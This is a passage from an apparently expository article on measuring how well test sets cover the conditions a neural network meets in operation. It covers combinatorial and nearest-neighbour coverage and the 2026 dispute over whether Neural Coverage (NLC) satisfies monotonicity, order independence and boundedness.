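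In the 43% figure, snowy days count as much as rainy nights, although rainy nights are eight times as common. The missing combinations account for 120 of 1,000 operational images, or 12%, so they could add at most 12 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

The score also depends on the size of the operational sample. If one image in 2,000 shows snow at night, a sample of 1,000 has a 39% chance of including one, and a larger sample will usually reveal more rare combinations. A single mislabelled image can also add a false combination. The list of missing combinations is often more useful than the score, because a tester can check each entry and collect images to fill the gap.

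The measure accounts only for the attributes in the list. If nobody records whether the lens is dirty, a test set with no dirty-lens images can still score a perfect 0. Adding attributes helps, but someone must label every image for each one. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* replaces hand-chosen attributes with a latent space trained to push different classes apart, and reports that this makes the measure better at anticipating classification errors. The paper also cites evidence that the usefulness of combinatorial coverage depends heavily on the dataset.

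### Nearest-neighbour coverage

A tester can compare test images with images from operation without a list of attributes by using features from a pretrained network. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure to check whether a generative model's images cover the variety in real images. A tester can adapt it by using a sample from operation as the real images and the test set as the generated ones.

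For each of $N$ operational points $X_i$, the program finds the distance $r_k(X_i)$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other operational points. That distance is the radius of the point's neighbourhood. Coverage is the share of operational points with at least one test $Y_j$ in their neighbourhood:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists j:\ \|Y_j-X_i\|\le r_k(X_i)\big]$$

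Suppose each image has one feature, the operational values are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 8, and $k$ is 1. The radii are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. Tests at 1.5, 2.5 and 5 cover the points at 1, 2 and 4, but no test lies within 1 of 7 or 8, so coverage is 60%. Moving the tests to 1.5, 4 and 7.5 raises coverage to 100%.

An advantage of this measure is that its expected value is known when both sets come from the same distribution. Around any operational point, the other points of both sets are then in random order of distance. The point remains uncovered only if its $k$ nearest neighbours all come from operation. If there are $M$ tests, this gives

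$$\mathbb{E}[\text{coverage}]=1-\frac{(N-1)\cdots(N-k)}{(M+N-1)\cdots(M+N-k)}$$

For large sets of equal size, the expected coverage of a perfectly representative test set is close to $1-1/2^k$. Naeem and colleagues recommend 10,000 images in each set and $k=5$, which gives an expected coverage of 96.9%. With 1,000 tests and 10,000 operational images, the expected coverage is only 38%. A tester should therefore compare the score with the expected coverage for the same set sizes and $k$, not with 100%.

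Each operational image counts equally, so common conditions have more weight than rare ones, whereas latent-space coverage gives its cells equal weight. For example, 1,000 operational images might follow the weather probabilities used earlier (70% clear, 20% rain, 9% fog and 1% snow), with 250 tests in each kind of weather. If each kind forms a separate region in feature space, and the tests there have the same distribution as the operational images, the formula can be applied to each region. Clear weather has a coverage of 78%, because 250 tests are spread among 700 operational images, and the other three are at 98% or more. Overall coverage is 84.5%, compared with 96.9% for a test set with the same weather proportions as operation. The measure therefore detects some of the difference in proportions as well as missing conditions.

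For the same reason, it is poor at detecting gaps in rare conditions. Leaving out snow would lower coverage by at most one percentage point. A set-difference score would clearly flag the missing snow if weather were among the listed attributes.

A test image far from everything seen in operation doesn't raise coverage, because it falls into none of the neighbourhoods. But it lowers a companion measure, density, which counts how many neighbourhoods each test falls into, averages over the tests and divides by $k$. In the example, the tests at 1.5, 2.5 and 5 have a density of 5/3. Adding a fourth test at 20 lowers the density to 5/4 and leaves coverage at 60%.

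Naeem and colleagues tested coverage on real digits, keeping an even mix of classes in the reference set and making the digit 0 increasingly common in a second set. Coverage fell gradually, but recall, an older measure that draws the neighbourhoods around the generated images instead, barely changed until over 90% of the second set were 0s. When they added distorted images of faces and bedrooms, recall rose by 11% to 15% and coverage by less than 2%.

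Their coverage scores could change greatly with the choice of features. They scored computer-generated digits and spoken words (as pictures of their sound frequencies) using VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, and again using a version with random, untrained weights and 64 output features. For the spoken words, coverage was 0.020 with the trained network and 0.653 with the random one. They considered the higher score more sensible because the generated sounds included a variety of spoken digits. They recommend random features for data that look very different from ImageNet photographs.

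Aghababaeyan and colleagues used features from a trained VGG-16 network for handwritten digits, the kind of data Naeem and colleagues warn about. The resulting diversity score still rose with the number of digit classes, so the features carried some relevant information. However, a different network might rank the same test sets differently.

*A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) shows that coverage is a special case of a broader recall measure and finds density unreliable for large samples. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes versions of both measures that are meant to be more robust and easier to interpret.

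To check whether a set of features registers a condition, a tester can remove that condition from the tests and measure coverage again. In the table of weather and time of day, 31% of operational images are from the night. If a test set matches operation and coverage starts at 97%, deleting all the night images should lower it to about 67%. If coverage hardly changes, the features do not separate night from day, and a high score does not show that the tests include enough night scenes.

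## Neural Coverage and the 2026 dispute over what a coverage measure must satisfy

Feature-space measures describe test inputs without using the network under test. Other criteria use the network's activations, but several studies had found that these track failures poorly. In 2023, Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed a replacement, Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely each layer's outputs spread over a test set. Jinhan Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argued in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC does not qualify as a coverage criterion. Kim and one of those colleagues, Shin Yoo, had proposed a rival measure, surprise adequacy, with Robert Feldt in 2018.

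### From eight requirements to a formula

Yuan, Pang and Wang started from eight requirements. By their analysis, NLC is the only measure that meets them all. A measure should:

1. describe a neuron's output as a continuous number, without a threshold;
2. take account of correlations between neurons;
3. describe how the outputs of each layer are distributed;
4. take account of density, because outputs cluster in some regions and are rare in others;
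5. be able to use knowledge from the training data;
6. run as matrix operations, which graphics processors perform quickly;
7. update cheaply when new tests arrive;
8. have no settings for the tester to choose.

NLC uses covariances. If $o_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test set, the covariance of neurons $i$ and $j$ is

$$\varsigma_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[(o_i-\mathbb{E}[o_i])(o_j-\mathbb{E}[o_j])\big]$$

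It is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, NLC averages the absolute values of all the covariances, and the network's score is the sum over its layers:

$$NLC_l=\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}|\varsigma_{ij}|,\qquad NLC=\sum_l NLC_l$$

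In the six-neuron network, the first-layer activations are (0.3, 0.2, 0) for input P and (0.9, 0, 0.4) for input Q. On the three neurons, each input is 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 from the average. With only two tests, each of the nine absolute covariances is the product of two of these distances, so they add up to $(0.3+0.1+0.2)^2=0.36$. Dividing by nine gives a layer score of 0.04. In the second layer, the distances are 1.1, 0.7 and 1.1, which gives a score of $8.41/9$, or 0.93. NLC is the sum of the two layer scores, 0.97.

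Adding input R to P and Q raises NLC to 5.9. Adding a thousand more copies of P instead lowers it to about 0.004, although these copies would not change the score on any of the older neuron criteria. NLC therefore depends on the proportions of inputs in a test set as well as on which regions they reach.

### The 2023 experiments

Scores from different criteria have different scales, so Yuan, Pang and Wang compared how the criteria rank test sets. They decided in advance which set should score higher and checked whether each criterion gave it the higher score.

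To test whether NLC reflects diversity, they used three sets of images. The first was an ordinary test set of 10,000 images. The second contained 10,000 variants of 100 of these images, made by adding random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel. The third contained ten times as many variants of 100 images. They expected the ordinary set to score highest and the smaller noisy set lowest. They reported that NLC correlates significantly with diversity in both classification and generation, on images and text.

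To test whether coverage criteria respond to failures, Yuan, Pang and Wang scored sets of adversarial examples made with PGD or Carlini–Wagner. They expected these sets to score higher than the ordinary test set, and under many existing criteria they did. They then altered 1,000 ordinary images with the same attacks, but not enough to change the network's predictions. They expected these images to score lower than the full test set, because there were a tenth as many and they caused no new mistakes. Only NLC scored them lower, and Yuan, Pang and Wang concluded that the other criteria react to the alteration itself rather than to failures.

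They also used NLC to guide fuzzing and reported that this exposed more diverse errors of higher quality.

### Monotonicity, order independence and boundedness

The review judges NLC by three properties of ordinary code coverage. Monotonicity means that adding tests never lowers the score $f$, so $f(X)\le f(Y)$ whenever test set $X$ is contained in test set $Y$. Order independence means that the order of the tests doesn't affect the score. Boundedness means that the score has a known maximum, so a tester can tell how much remains to be done.

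Suppose a neuron's output ranged from −12 to 12 on the training data, and this range is divided into four equal sections. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 reach the outer sections, which gives a k-multisection coverage of 50%. Two more tests, at +5 and −5, reach the inner sections and raise it to 100%. The four tests give 100% in any order, and no further test can change the result. Criteria that record which items a test set has reached have all three properties, because a later test cannot undo what an earlier one reached.

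The demand for monotonicity is much older than neural network testing. In *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (1986), Weyuker made it one of her axioms for judging whether a program has been tested enough. She argued that if a program is adequately tested, running more tests should not make it inadequately tested. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), explain that an adequacy criterion can be a rule for when to stop testing or a measurement from 0 to 1 of how adequate the tests are.

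### Why the order of the tests can change NLC

For a layer with a single neuron, NLC is the variance of that neuron's output. Kim and colleagues give the example of two tests with outputs of +10 and −10, which have a mean of 0 and a variance of $(100+100)/2=100$. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to $(100+100+25+25)/4=62.5$. The larger set still finds every failure the smaller one does, and it could find more if the new inputs are boundary cases.

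Yuan, Pang and Wang had partly recognised this problem and proposed updating the score only when it rises. A program that follows this rule ignores tests that would lower the score, so the final score depends on the order of the tests. In the example, if the program starts with +10 and −10, it records 100 and ignores the other two tests. If it starts with +5 and −5, it records 25, then keeps the other two tests and ends with 62.5. If it processes the tests one at a time in the order +10, −5, −10, +5, it keeps the first three and ends with 72.2.

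To measure this effect on real networks, Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times and computed NLC each time. The table shows how far the lowest of the 20 scores fell below the highest.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNet V2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

These figures are the widest gaps among 20 runs, so the typical variation was smaller. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was about 1% of the score. A gap of a few percent between two test sets could still be due to the order of their inputs, particularly on ImageNet. Keeping the order fixed gave the same score every time, but the choice of order is arbitrary.

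Only the update rule causes the order effect. A tester with a finished test set can apply the original formula to all of it at once and get one score, but adding tests may then lower that score.

Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure, such as one based on volume, could be both monotone and order independent. For a single neuron, the equivalent of volume is the distance between the lowest and highest outputs. The tests at +10 and −10 give a distance of 20, and the total for all four tests is also 20, whatever their order. But this distance depends only on the two extreme tests. Kim and colleagues expect measures of this kind to need a lot of computation for real layers and to be hard to interpret as percentages.

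### No maximum score

NLC has no upper bound either. In the six-neuron network, adding the invalid input (50, 0) to P and Q raises the score from 0.97 to about 25,600. A program that searches for a higher NLC without checking validity would keep such inputs.

The score also depends on the scale of the weights. Suppose a developer multiplies the first-layer weights of the six-neuron network by 10 and divides the second-layer weights by 10. The second-layer activations stay the same for every input, so the network gives the same outputs. But the first layer's score on P and Q rises from 0.04 to 4, and NLC rises from 0.97 to 4.93. A tester therefore cannot tell from the NLC score alone whether a test set is thorough.

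Surprise coverage is bounded only because the tester chooses an upper limit, and NLC's eighth requirement was meant to avoid this kind of setting. Kim and colleagues doubt that a criterion can be continuous, free of settings and usable as a measure of progress all at once.

Even for ordinary programs, a known maximum doesn't fully solve the problem of when to stop testing. Some branches can never run, and no algorithm can always identify them. Weyuker points out that a tester who has reached 80% branch coverage may not know whether the remaining 20% needs more tests or is unreachable.

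### Correlated neurons and dominant layers

The review also questions whether NLC uses the covariances well. Kim and colleagues compare two covariance matrices for a layer of three neurons:

$$\Sigma_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&1&0\\1&4&1\\0&1&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_2=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\0&4&0\\2&0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

In $\Sigma_1$, the second neuron is correlated with both of the others. In $\Sigma_2$, only the first and third neurons are correlated, and more strongly. The absolute values of the entries add up to 16 in both matrices, so the layer scores 1.78 either way.

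Each covariance between two different neurons appears twice in the matrix, so strongly correlated outputs raise NLC. A layer of two neurons, each with a variance of 1, scores $(1+|\rho|)/2$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. A test set that varies the neurons independently therefore scores 0.5, while one that always moves them together scores 1.

Kim and colleagues propose the determinant of the covariance matrix instead. It measures the volume over which the outputs spread, much as geometric diversity does for image features. The determinant is 56 for $\Sigma_1$ and 48 for $\Sigma_2$. For the two neurons it is $1-\rho^2$, which falls to zero when they always move together. But it takes longer to compute and is zero whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests, so P and Q together would score zero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it does not solve the three main problems.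 With a single neuron, the determinant is the variance, so it also falls from 100 to 62.5.

Adding up the layer scores causes a further problem, because layers work on different scales. In the six-neuron example, the second layer accounts for 96% of the score on P and Q. On the real networks, Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed over 89% of NLC in every case, so NLC mostly measures variation in that layer. They suggest reporting each layer separately, though two test sets may then have no clear ranking if one scores higher on some layers and the other on the rest.

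### Which test set should score higher

The 2023 rankings depend on the orders that Yuan, Pang and Wang assumed. Kim and colleagues object that coverage, diversity and the ability to reveal faults are different. A test set of only adversarial examples may expose many failures but leave most ordinary cases untested, so it isn't obvious that it should have higher coverage. They also argue that altered images that don't change the network's prediction can be useful tests, because they lie closer to the point where the prediction would change.

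To test this, Kim and colleagues made 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network with DeepCrime, a tool that seeds faults resembling developers' mistakes. The ordinary test images detected 44 mutants, and altered images whose predictions stayed the same detected 46. This small difference shows only that the altered images can do about as well. They describe altering the test set for this comparison, rather than a sample of 1,000. If they altered all of it, the comparison doesn't test Yuan, Pang and Wang's argument that an altered set a tenth of the size should score lower because it is smaller.

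Their counterexample on diversity compares histograms of neuron activations. They chose 100 varied images, one from each of 100 clusters, and made a large set of noisy copies. The average histogram of the copies was close to that of the full test set, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.00008. When all 100 images came from a single cluster, the divergence was 0.0114, over 140 times as large, so the result depends heavily on which images are copied. But ten thousand noisy copies of 100 photographs still show only 100 scenes, so a matching histogram means that a set resembles the full test set on average, not that it is equally varied.

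These objections weaken the ranking results but don't show that NLC ranks test sets badly. The review calls the fuzzing experiment "straightforward and properly-designed". It recommends that future studies compare criteria on real or seeded faults, and suggests measuring how strongly a criterion responds as a test set grows.

### The authors' position and later evidence

Yuan, Pang and Wang had already argued in 2023 that coverage of a neural network is not directly comparable to coverage of code. They advised developers to look for tests that make NLC as high as possible, which doesn't require NLC to have a maximum. Kim and colleagues agree that, apart from the problem of falling scores, NLC can be useful for guiding test generation and perhaps for comparing test sets. They object that it gives developers no indication of when to stop testing. Yuan, Pang and Wang appear not to have published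 a reply to the review by October 2026.

Later experiments with language models had the same difficulty. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) measured coverage on Llama-2, BERT and T5 before and after adding adversarial samples. Coverage rose under nearly all the criteria, but never under the original NLC. Under a version called NLC+, it rose only in some cases, which the paper attributes to the order of the samples. The rise under the other criteria is weak evidence in their favour, because coverage under most of them cannot fall when a test set grows.

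### Why an estimate should be able to fall

A failure-rate estimate measures something different from a coverage criterion. It should not be monotone, because new test results can be evidence for a higher or a lower rate. Suppose the four inputs with outputs of +10, −10, +5 and −5 are random draws from operation, and the network fails only on the first. The estimated failure rate is 50% after two tests and 25% after four. If the network instead fails only on the input with output +5, the estimate rises from 0% to 25%.

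Updating the estimate only when it rises would make it badly biased. If the true failure rate is 1%, there is a 9.6% chance of at least one failure in the first ten tests. After such a failure, the reported rate would stay at 10% or higher, however many correct answers followed.

A theorem in Weyuker's paper explains the conflict in general. Suppose a criterion accepts a test set only if the program passes every test in it, and suppose it accepts some set for a program that contains an error. If the criterion is monotone, the set must remain adequate when an input that triggers the error is added. But the program fails that test, so the enlarged set is not adequate. A monotone criterion of this kind therefore cannot accept any test set for an incorrect program. Weyuker concluded that correctness should not be part of adequacy, whereas a failure-rate estimate gives only information about correctness.

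An estimate does not have to be bounded or independent of test order either. DeepEST is unbiased, although its estimate at a single step can exceed 100% and its result depends on the order of the tests. A tester can stop once the uncertainty around an estimate is small enough, whatever the estimate's value.

Weyuker also deliberately left the operational profile out of adequacy. In her example, testers of a text formatter that secretaries will use for letters might skip the features secretaries don't need, but the program may later go to programmers who do need them. She argued that people find uses for features that were "never going to be used", so an adequate test set should not depend on who the first users are. Zhu and colleagues likewise treat reliability estimation as a separate task, to which adequate testing contributes confidence.

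NLC depends on the proportions of a test set but does not compare them with those found in operation. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which also uses means and covariances, does compare two sets, and a tester could apply the same formula to a neuron's outputs. Suppose these outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 in operation. The tests at +5 and −5 have the same mean and standard deviation, so their distance from operation is 0, and their NLC is 25. The tests at +10 and −10 have a distance of $(10-5)^2=25$ and an NLC of 100. All four together have a distance of 8.4 and an NLC of 62.5. In this example, test sets that resemble operation less score higher on NLC.
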